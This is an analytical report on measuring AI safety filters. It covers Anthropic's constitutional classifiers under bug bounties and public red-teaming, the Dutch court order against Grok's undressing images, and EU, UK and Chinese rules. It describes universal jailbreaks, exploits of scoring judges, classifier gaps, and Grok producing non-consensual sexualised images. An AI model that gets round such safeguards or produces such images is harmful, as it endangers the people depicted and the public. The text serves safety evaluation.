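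This result rules out a prompt filter that needs much less computation than the model, doesn't use the model's internal workings, and is guaranteed to work for every possible model. This matters to a regulator or an outside company that wants to attach one standard filter to any system. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights. They also note that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since a large filter would add cost and delay.

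The theorem proves that such models exist. It doesn't show that a given commercial model is one of them, or how often, if ever, any particular filter in use fails. It also doesn't rule out an effective filter that has as much computing power as the model or reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proof may seem contrived, but argue that real models have shown comparable hidden behaviour.

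Their result on output filters covers even filters that use more computing power than the model, but only when the harm is itself hard to recognise, as with a business plan whose damage appears only years later. It does not apply to answers that a filter can easily recognise as harmful, such as a plain recipe for a bomb.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they add that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Both claims go further than the theorem. A filter without a guarantee may still stop nearly all the harmful requests that people actually send, and how many it stops has to be measured.

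## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers under red-teaming

Anthropic has published results from a series of tests of its constitutional classifiers, safety filters meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early test, 183 people tried to defeat the filter and none met the standard for success. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people passed every level against a different version.

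### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train a filter from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the chemistry example, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no training to refuse writes questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add a set of harmless questions and train a language model to tell harmful content from harmless. To cover a new danger, they edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

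The first version had an input classifier, which filtered prompts, and an output classifier. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete response was to be harmful and stopped the response once that estimate passed a threshold.

### The threshold

A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1.

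| Threshold | Harmless exchanges refused | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44% | 0.006% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.33% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% |

A threshold misses no harmful exchanges only if it blocks every exchange. A better classifier moves the score curves for harmless and harmful exchanges further apart. If the harmful scores centred on 6 instead of 4, a threshold that refused 0.1 percent of harmless exchanges would miss only 0.18 percent of harmful ones.

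Even a low rate of false refusals matters because harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in a million seek help with a weapon, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and refuses 0.38 percent of all other requests will block about 3,800 harmless requests, or 400 for each harmful one it stops.

Sharma and colleagues therefore set limits on wrongful refusals first. The filter could refuse at most 5 percent of single questions from WildChat, for example. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. So the company chooses how many wrongful refusals it will accept, and the miss rate is the lowest the classifiers can reach within that limit.

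### No universal jailbreak from 183 people

The first prototype Anthropic tested leaned so heavily towards safety that it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, making it impractical as a product.

Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 800 people applied and the company invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Each participant had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. An automated judge compared the answers with those of an unrestricted model and passed those that scored at least half as well.

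The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions.

However, the filter let harmful answers through. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-score standard. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers exploited the scoring and were scored as more useful than they were. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as the unrestricted model. The clean result therefore applies to universal jailbreaks and doesn't show that the filter's miss rate is near zero.

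The count of zero universal jailbreaks depended on excluding one report that seemed to contain one. The attack worked because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues left it out because they attributed the failure to the installation rather than the classifier. That is reasonable for judging the classifier, but a user would have received the text either way.

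Each expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, so the 183 people make 183 trials. With zero successes, the exact formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.6 percent on the success rate per person. Counting the software error as a success would raise the bound to about 2.6 percent.

### Ten thousand synthetic prompts

Anthropic then built a more practical version of the filter, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it automatically with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the paper, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded against Claude without the filter, and 4.4 percent succeeded with it.

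With 10,000 independent trials, the sampling error on 4.4 percent would be about 0.4 percentage points. But the prompts all aimed at the same ten questions and combined a limited stock of known techniques, so the number of independent trials was much smaller. Sharma and colleagues did hold back 5,681 prompts built from techniques that did not appear in the training data. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

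An attacker can try repeatedly to get past a filter that blocks 95.6 percent of attacks. If each attempt were drawn independently at random from the prompts used to measure that rate, 20 attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success.

The filter increased refusals and computing much less than the prototype did. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. It increased the computing required by 23.7 percent. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, where harmless and harmful content are most alike.

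### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude model protected by classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, and an automated judge that told participants whether an answer passed. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic ruled that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid out $55,000.

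Anthropic describes 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its later *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) specifies that the 339 are the people who got past the classifiers on the first question, so the count excludes anyone who tried and never did. The success rate among everyone who tried was therefore probably lower than 4 in 339. Passing the first question also means that each of the 339 got at least one answer that the judge considered harmful.

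| | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 183 active participants | 339 who passed the first question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after a submission | Automatic verdicts |
| Cleared every question with one method | 0 | 1 |
| Cleared every question by any means | Not the test | 4 |

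Four in 339 is 1.2 percent, which is below the 1.6 percent that the bounty could not rule out. If each of the 183 people in the bounty had a 1.2 percent chance of success, there would still be an 11 percent chance that all of them failed. The one universal jailbreak is a closer comparison, because the bounty asked for a universal jailbreak. At a rate of 1 in 339, 183 people would find none 58 percent of the time, so the bounty was more likely than not to find none even if its filter was no stronger than the one in the challenge.

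Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference was luck. The prototype may have been harder to beat, since it refused so much more, and the questions and feedback also differed. But the prototype's clean result never ruled out the later jailbreaks.

### What people find that samples don't

A random sample of ordinary conversations would almost certainly contain no universal jailbreak, even if one existed, because ordinary users aren't looking for one. The people in the challenge searched for one deliberately, dropping approaches that failed and developing those that nearly worked. In one week they found a jailbreak that millions of random prompts might not contain.

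Red-teaming also measures effort, which a harm rate leaves out. Anthropic estimates that the four people who succeeded each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Active participants averaged about 26 hours in the bounty and 11 in the challenge, so many who failed may have stopped too early. The 50-hour average would be higher if the others had continued until they succeeded and were included.

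The successful answers also scored lower on average than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions, in one case 6.0 against 9.6. Anthropic's explanation is that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't necessarily reflect the best answers they could have got.

Red-teaming has no defined population to sample from. A bound of 1.6 percent per person would have a precise meaning if the 183 were a random sample of all possible attackers. But Anthropic chose the 405 from the applicants for their experience, free time and ethical judgment, and ethical judgment is an odd criterion when the concern is people who want to build weapons. A determined group might have more time, money and automated tools than anyone in the bounty. It might also do worse, because it would have no judge to confirm that an answer was correct.

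A success rate per person also understates the danger, because once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 in 339 chance of finding one, the chance of at least one person succeeding would be about 95 percent.

When Anthropic began to protect its most capable models with classifiers in May 2025, it did not claim that the filter would be 100 percent effective. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and that it could repair the filter quickly each time. In one trial, the company generated variations on attacks from the first half of its red-teaming records and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half then fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, but the rate of wrongful refusals on a set of hard biology questions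 rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

### Two filters, one behind the other

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a tenth of the prompts from the bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5 percent.

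Those figures show that the output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input classifier, but not whether the two fail independently. Determining that would also require knowing how often the output classifier misses attacks in general.

Suppose two filters each miss 1 percent of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same output 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 0.5 percent of harmful outputs defeat both filters for some shared reason, and that each filter's remaining misses are independent. Each filter still misses 1 percent, so a separate test of either one would give the same result as before. But the joint miss rate is

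0.005 + 0.995 × (0.005/0.995)² = 0.005025

which is about 1 in 200, or 50 times higher. Out of a million harmful outputs, about 5,000 get through instead of 100. A third filter with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent filters would miss 1 in a million, while these three would still miss 1 in 200.

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and filters trained on the same synthetic data have an obvious reason to fail together too. Testing the filters together on the same harmful outputs can reveal these shared failures. If 0.5 percent of harmful outputs get past every filter, a test of about 600 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

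One of the two original classifiers checked only the prompt and the other only the response, so neither could detect harm that appears only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had learned to exploit this gap.

### The successor classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. The new filter took 50% more compute to run, so they first screened exchanges with a classifier that needs little compute and passed only the suspicious ones to the better classifier.

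The production version uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe is a weighted sum of activations that Claude already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than either could alone. This is some evidence that their errors overlap less, but it is far from showing that the errors are independent.

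Each system then went through a bounty with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
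| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds about 1 percent to the computing required, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version. Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests.

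The savings in computation are far better established than the gain in safety. If the production version were no better than the pair of separate classifiers, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the pair. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the newer systems a little under 5 percent of the time. That figure is too low, because attempts by the same person build on one another. The questions, the payments and the Claude model behind the filter also changed between tests.

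Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the production version. Testers found four for the pair of separate classifiers, about one per 174,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time.

The two-stage system is a better illustration because this time the filter stayed the same. In 569,000 bounty attempts, no single method answered all eight questions in enough detail. At the earlier system's rate, a result this clean would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so it was probably good evidence of progress. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and British government testers also found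 a universal jailbreak in one of the company's safeguards, and that the company did more than patch that weakness.

Testing has since become continuous. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak against eight biological questions, and has had more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The company has changed the classifiers repeatedly, and it generally runs a separate bounty before releasing a significant change. Testing before release is right because the old version's clean trials don't carry over to the new one.

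### Traffic that never reached the filter

All of these tests attacked a filter that was switched on. Citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

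Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other sources.

Participants in the bounties could not have found this gap, because they attacked a version of Claude with the classifiers running. If a share c of harmful outputs takes a route without a filter, and the filter misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is c + (1 − c) × m. If 1 percent takes the unfiltered route and the filter misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest, the overall miss rate is 1.01 percent, and even a perfect filter would lower it only to 1 percent.

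## Grok's image tool in court, and what regulators accept as proof

In March 2026 a Dutch court had to decide whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, had safeguards that worked against one kind of harmful output from its chatbot, Grok. Grok also makes images and videos, and people can use it through its app, its website and the social network X.

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform, and many used it to undress people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and announced technical restrictions on 14 January. The Guardian reported on 16 January that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them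 stripping to bikinis. xAI tightened its safeguards again on 20 January.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, demanded on 4 February that xAI and X stop generating and distributing non-consensual sexual images. It got no answer at first and went to court. In its *Interim Judgement* of 26 March 2026 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2026:3106), the Amsterdam District Court granted nearly everything Offlimits asked for. Jahangir calls the ruling the first binding European court order against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content (*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026).

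### What xAI denied and what Offlimits produced

xAI and X told the court that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already met them. On child sexual abuse material, they said that safeguards added on 4 January made it impossible for Grok to respond to such requests. On undressing images of real people, their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed them. In the same proceedings they also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100 percent compliance.

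On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a photograph of him. Grok did not check whether he had consented, and xAI did not dispute this. The judge's reasoning dates the lawyers' denial to the same day, but the judgment's list of facts dates the letter to 6 March.

Offlimits also submitted images of a girl it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised but showed no explicit nudity. The girl was fictional, so nobody could establish her age, and the judge left open whether the image was illegal.

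### Doubt about the safeguards

In this civil case, the judge found that xAI and X had not concretely shown that their safeguards were effective, while Offlimits had raised at least justified doubt about them. That doubt counted against the defendants, unlike reasonable doubt about guilt in a criminal trial. Offlimits did not have to prove how often the safeguards failed, because these were summary proceedings, in which a judge gives a provisional ruling on what is plausible.

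The judge gave several reasons for the doubt. The claim that abuse images were impossible contradicted the claim that a full guarantee was impossible. The company had described its January measures as covering Grok inside X and the chatbot on grok.com, but apparently not the separate app, and the judge could not see why. The judge also cited the existence of the video.

xAI replied that it had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. The company had also said that it never tested prompts that mention a minor's age, because doing so is illegal, and the judge thought this hard to square with a flat statement that such images were impossible.

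xAI also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that the company controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them alongside the users.

### One failure against any number of refusals

The claim "Grok can't produce this" means the harm rate is exactly zero, so one genuine example refutes it. Offlimits did not need to report how many attempts the video took. That number would matter for estimating the harm rate, but one success in 500 attempts refutes the claim as well as one in two.

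The only way to defend the claim is to challenge the example. Someone might have forged the screenshots, or made the video with a different program or before the safeguards took effect. It was therefore reasonable for xAI's lawyers to ask Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts and the dates. But the company did not go as far as disputing how the video was made, so the example still counted against the claim.

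Repeating the prompts could not show that they never produce unlawful videos. If a prompt produces one one time in ten, a single repeat will be refused 90 percent of the time, five repeats will all be refused 59 percent of the time, and ten will all be refused 35 percent of the time. It takes 29 refusals in a row to rule out a rate of one in ten at 95 percent confidence. The judgment does not record how many times xAI repeated each prompt.

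Even a thousand refusals would have covered only Grok inside X, the route that xAI tested, and only the wordings that Offlimits had already found. A company can also block a reported prompt within hours, so that every repeat is refused while similar wordings still work. Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, made a similar point when xAI asked at the hearing to see the foundation's findings so that it could adjust the service. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*, he said that adjusting prompts does not solve the problem.

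xAI had no trials of prompts that mention a minor's age, so the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for those prompts is 100 percent. Such trials are difficult to run because a prompt that gets past the filter may produce illegal material. A filter that only reads prompts is easier to test in principle, because the tester can record whether it rejects the text without running the generator. But that test would not cover the images the generator makes from prompts that pass.

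xAI's lawyers were right that nobody can give a 100 percent guarantee. The mistake was to make the categorical denial as well. A statement such as "Grok produced 2 such images in 20,000 attempts of this kind" would have been consistent with the video and would have given the court something to weigh.

### An order that allows no misses

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with any function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also banned material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban. The American company X Corp. faces the same restriction for undressing images only, because the court had no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional people distributed outside the Netherlands.

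Each of the three companies risks a penalty of 100,000 euros for every day or part of a day it fails to comply, up to 10 million euros. The judge added that xAI and X's Irish company will pay nothing if they make sure that producing the images is impossible, as they say it is.

The order therefore concerns results and makes no allowance for a low miss rate. Suppose people ask Grok for 1,000 undressing images of Dutch residents a day and its safeguards miss 1 request in 10,000. At least one image would get through on 9.5 percent of days. Over 100 days, that would cost about 950,000 euros if every breach were discovered. To keep expected misses to one a year, the company would need a miss rate of about 1 in 365,000. By the rule of three, showing that it had reached that rate would take about 1.1 million trials on requests of this kind without a miss.

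The court's order penalises actual breaches and does not require the companies to prove a zero rate, which answers the objection that it demands something no generator can promise. The judge had evidence of a recent breach, obtained without any technical attack on the system. The companies can also comply without perfecting the filter if they stop Grok from editing uploaded photographs, although the model could still draw some famous people from memory.

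The order's geographic reach is less clear. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can obey only by withdrawing the undressing function everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. The order's text mentions only people living in the Netherlands and material made or distributed there. xAI might comply with a narrower block if its filter could reliably recognise Dutch residents, but it is hard to see how a filter could do that from a photograph.

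### Reuters' two rounds of tests

Reuters tested Grok more systematically early in 2026, after X had announced its restrictions. Its reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of people, and Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In a second round, it did so for 29 of 43. Grok complied even when users said that the people shown had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* also notes. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a policy change or from randomness.

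A standard test for comparing two proportions shows why. The rates are 81.8 and 67.4 percent, a drop of 14.4 percentage points. If nothing changed between the rounds, the best estimate of the common rate is 74 out of 98, or 75.5 percent. With that rate, chance alone gives the difference between the rounds a standard error of

√[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] = 0.0875

or 8.75 points. The observed drop is 1.64 times as large. A gap of at least that size, in either direction, would occur about 10 percent of the time with no change at all, so the p-value is about 0.10. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation in this calculation and is more cautious with small samples, gives about 0.15.

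A p-value of 0.10 does not show that nothing changed, because the data are consistent with both a substantial improvement and no improvement. The 95 percent interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. Reuters would have needed about 143 prompts in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of the size it observed.

The calculation also treats the prompts as independent. If some were variations on others, so that the 98 prompts gave only as much information as 65 independent ones, the p-value would rise to about 0.18. The comparison would have been more precise if the same photographs and wordings had been sent several times in each round. Differences between prompts would then have cancelled out, and the repeats would have directly measured how much responses to the same prompt vary.

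The data can't show whether Grok had become somewhat safer, but they clearly show that its safeguards didn't make it safe. After the second round, the true failure rate for prompts like these was probably between a half and four fifths.

If Grok's filter had been much better and failed on only 1 percent of such prompts, there would have been a 65 percent chance that all 43 in the second round came out clean. That result would have been more misleading, because a journalist would have had nothing to report, yet the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been 6.7 percent. Offlimits could have found a failure the following week without contradicting the test.

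### What has happened since

Offlimits said after the ruling that it was "100 percent certain" that xAI would appeal. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of an appeal judgment or of xAI or X paying a penalty. The lack of reported penalties is weak evidence that the images have stopped, because the companies owe nothing until someone finds and proves a breach.

Regulators have moved more slowly than the court. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. It was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed X's risk assessments in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual reports. In one, it described child sexual abuse material as a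 highly adversarial area but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it.

The Commission has fined X once under that law, for 120 million euros in a separate case, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Ireland's data protection authority opened an investigation of X in February.

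Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January. The regulator narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. British law requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering such content, so Ofcom has to judge X's systems as a whole, and one bad image will not decide the case. Ofcom can fine X up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

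Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is asking the High Court to make xAI build lasting safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, the court will have to decide, like the one in Amsterdam, what xAI must show to prove that it has complied. In the United States, a federal judge has left Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes in force while xAI challenges it on constitutional grounds (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*).

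### The EU ban requires reasonable measures

EU lawmakers reacted to the Grok affair by adding a ban on such systems to the AI Act. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Unlike the Amsterdam order, the ban does not require that the images never appear.

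The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain what the lawmakers meant, divide systems into two groups. The law bans outright the sale of systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It bans other systems only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. General-purpose image generators like Grok would normally fall into the second group.

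Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Foreseeable misuse includes attempts to get round the safeguards without significant technical changes to the system. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. One harmful image is therefore not by itself a violation, although ignoring a report of one could be.

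The recitals set no failure rate, number of trials or confidence level, which leaves the meaning of "reproducible" open to argument. If a prompt produces an unlawful image 1 time in 100, an inspector who repeats it 20 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing only refusals and might conclude that nobody can reproduce the failure. Someone who repeats it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unlawful image. xAI's defence that it had repeated Offlimits' prompts and got refusals might therefore carry more weight under this ban than it did in Amsterdam, but its value would depend on the number of repeats.

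The word "demonstrably" requires test data, because a provider can't show that it has reduced a likelihood without measuring it before and after, on requests like those abusers send. On a strict reading, a list of installed safeguards, which is most of what xAI's lawyers gave Offlimits, would not be enough.

The ban is also narrower than the public argument about Grok. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity that keeps the intimate parts hidden. Many of the bikini pictures from January would fall outside it, as might some of the images that Reuters counted as sexualised. A failure rate measured by Reuters' definition could therefore be far higher than one measured by the ban's.

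Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission has begun by writing to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to ask how they protect users from these tools. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not imply that a company has broken the law.

### China's pass mark

China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for safety tests. It builds on a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and has applied since November 2025. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement, obscenity, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the responses must be acceptable.

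A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable responses out of 1,000. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would then be 11.7 percent. The table gives the chance that a service passes such a test, assuming that the trials are independent and the people judging the responses make no mistakes.

| True failure rate on questions like those in the bank | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
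| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test is good at distinguishing a service that fails 8 percent of the time from one that fails 12 percent of the time, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, because services with either rate will pass almost every time. A perfect score would put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate, but the standard does not require one.

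An average over many kinds of risk can also hide a complete failure on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern obscene content and the service fails every one, its score drops by only 2.5 percentage points. It would still pass if it also failed 7 percent of the other questions.

In a second test, testers draw at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A service that answers 15 of 300 passes, though its true rate of wrongful answers could be as high as 7.6 percent. The standard also limits refusals of harmless questions to 5 percent, again on at least 300, so a service cannot pass by refusing everything.

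These thresholds would be far too loose for child abuse images or weapons instructions, and a pass under the standard doesn't mean that a service never fails. The standard's advantage over the EU ban is that an outsider can calculate what a pass means. The EU's wording is more flexible and could be much stricter in practice, but nobody will know how strict until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

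### The failure scores that companies publish

The EU test of adequacy refers to the state of the art, so the results that leading companies report for their own filters may become a yardstick. OpenAI's 2025 system card for Sora 2, its video generator, reports how often the safeguards failed to stop unsafe videos in tests with prompts collected through red-teaming. The miss rate was 1.6 percent for sexual content using a real person's likeness, about 4 percent for sexual content without a likeness, 4.9 percent for violence and gore, and 0.3 percent for self-harm.

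These figures come from prompts chosen for their difficulty, so they are closer to what an investigator or an abuser would meet, and the harm rate among ordinary users would be far lower. At a miss rate of 1.6 percent, someone sending independent prompts of the same difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting an unsafe video within 43 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 186. If the same rate applied to the 1,000 requests a day in the earlier example, about 16 unlawful images would get through each day, and a company under an order like the Amsterdam one would owe the full penalty every day.

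OpenAI also reported that these safeguards blocked about 2.4 percent of acceptable videos that used a person's likeness and 5.4 percent of acceptable videos that touched on self-harm.

Scores like these do not carry over from one release to the next. In October 2026 tests of image models from OpenAI and Google, the newer models failed more often than the older ones.

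## Monitoring after release and combining the evidence

A company has to keep measuring each release while people use it, which is called production monitoring. The easiest figure to collect is the number of outputs the filter blocks, but that count leaves out misses. If blocks fall by half in a week, attackers may have given up, or they may have found a way through. To count misses, reviewers have to read responses that the filter allowed.

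### Reading a sample of allowed responses

Suppose a service's filter allows 100 million responses a day. Reviewers check a random sample of 30,000 of them and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of harmful responses is 1 in 10,000, so the sample can't rule out as many as 10,000 misses a day.

The bound applies to allowed responses, but the filter's miss rate also depends on how many harmful responses it blocks. If the filter blocked 90,000 harmful responses that day, 10,000 misses would be a miss rate of 10 percent. If it blocked only 5,000, the same clean sample can't rule out a miss rate of two thirds.

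At 30 seconds each, reading 30,000 responses takes 250 hours, so companies use a model as a judge. A judge that is right 99 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless responses still produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If 1 in 10,000 allowed responses is harmful, the judge will flag about 3 harmful responses and 300 harmless ones in the sample, and people then have to read all the flagged responses.

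### Sampling more where the filter was unsure

Reviewers can use the classifier's scores to sample more heavily where misses are most likely. Suppose 1 million of the day's allowed responses scored just below the threshold and the other 99 million scored low. Reviewers draw 15,000 from each group. Each borderline response in the sample represents about 67 responses (1 million divided by 15,000), and each low-scoring one represents 6,600. To estimate the total number of misses, reviewers multiply the number of harmful responses found in each group by the number each one represents, then add the two results.

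If they find 30 harmful responses in the borderline group, the estimate is about 2,000 misses a day from that group. A plain random sample of 30,000 would have had a 55 percent chance of containing none of those misses. However, the bound on the low-scoring group is weaker. If they find no harmful responses there, the bound is 3 × 6,600, or about 20,000 misses a day, twice the bound from the plain sample.

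The method finds few of the harmful answers that the filter confidently scores as harmless. Suppose users discover a way of writing requests that makes the classifier give low scores to 5,000 harmful answers a day. On 47 percent of days, the reviewers' sample of 15,000 low-scoring responses will include none of them. Each one the reviewers do find raises that day's estimate by 6,600, so the estimates swing between too low and too high.

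OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company responded by tuning the thresholds. This catches responses that scored just below the old threshold, but one with a very low score would still get through.

Finding low-scoring misses takes a signal other than the filter's own score, such as user complaints, a classifier trained on different data, or the history of an account whose requests the filter keeps blocking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems the company runs to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These searches find some misses, but nobody knows what share, so they don't measure the total.

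### Checking the results every day

A company that samples responses every day may be tempted to act on the best day's result. If the true rate of harmful responses is exactly 1 in 10,000, a daily sample of 30,000 has a 5 percent chance of containing no harmful responses. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such clean day is 79 percent, so a company that announces a rate below 1 in 10,000 after its first clean day will probably make this false claim within a month. Daily tests for a rise in the rate can instead cause false alarms, about 18 a year at the usual 5 percent significance level if the rate stays the same.

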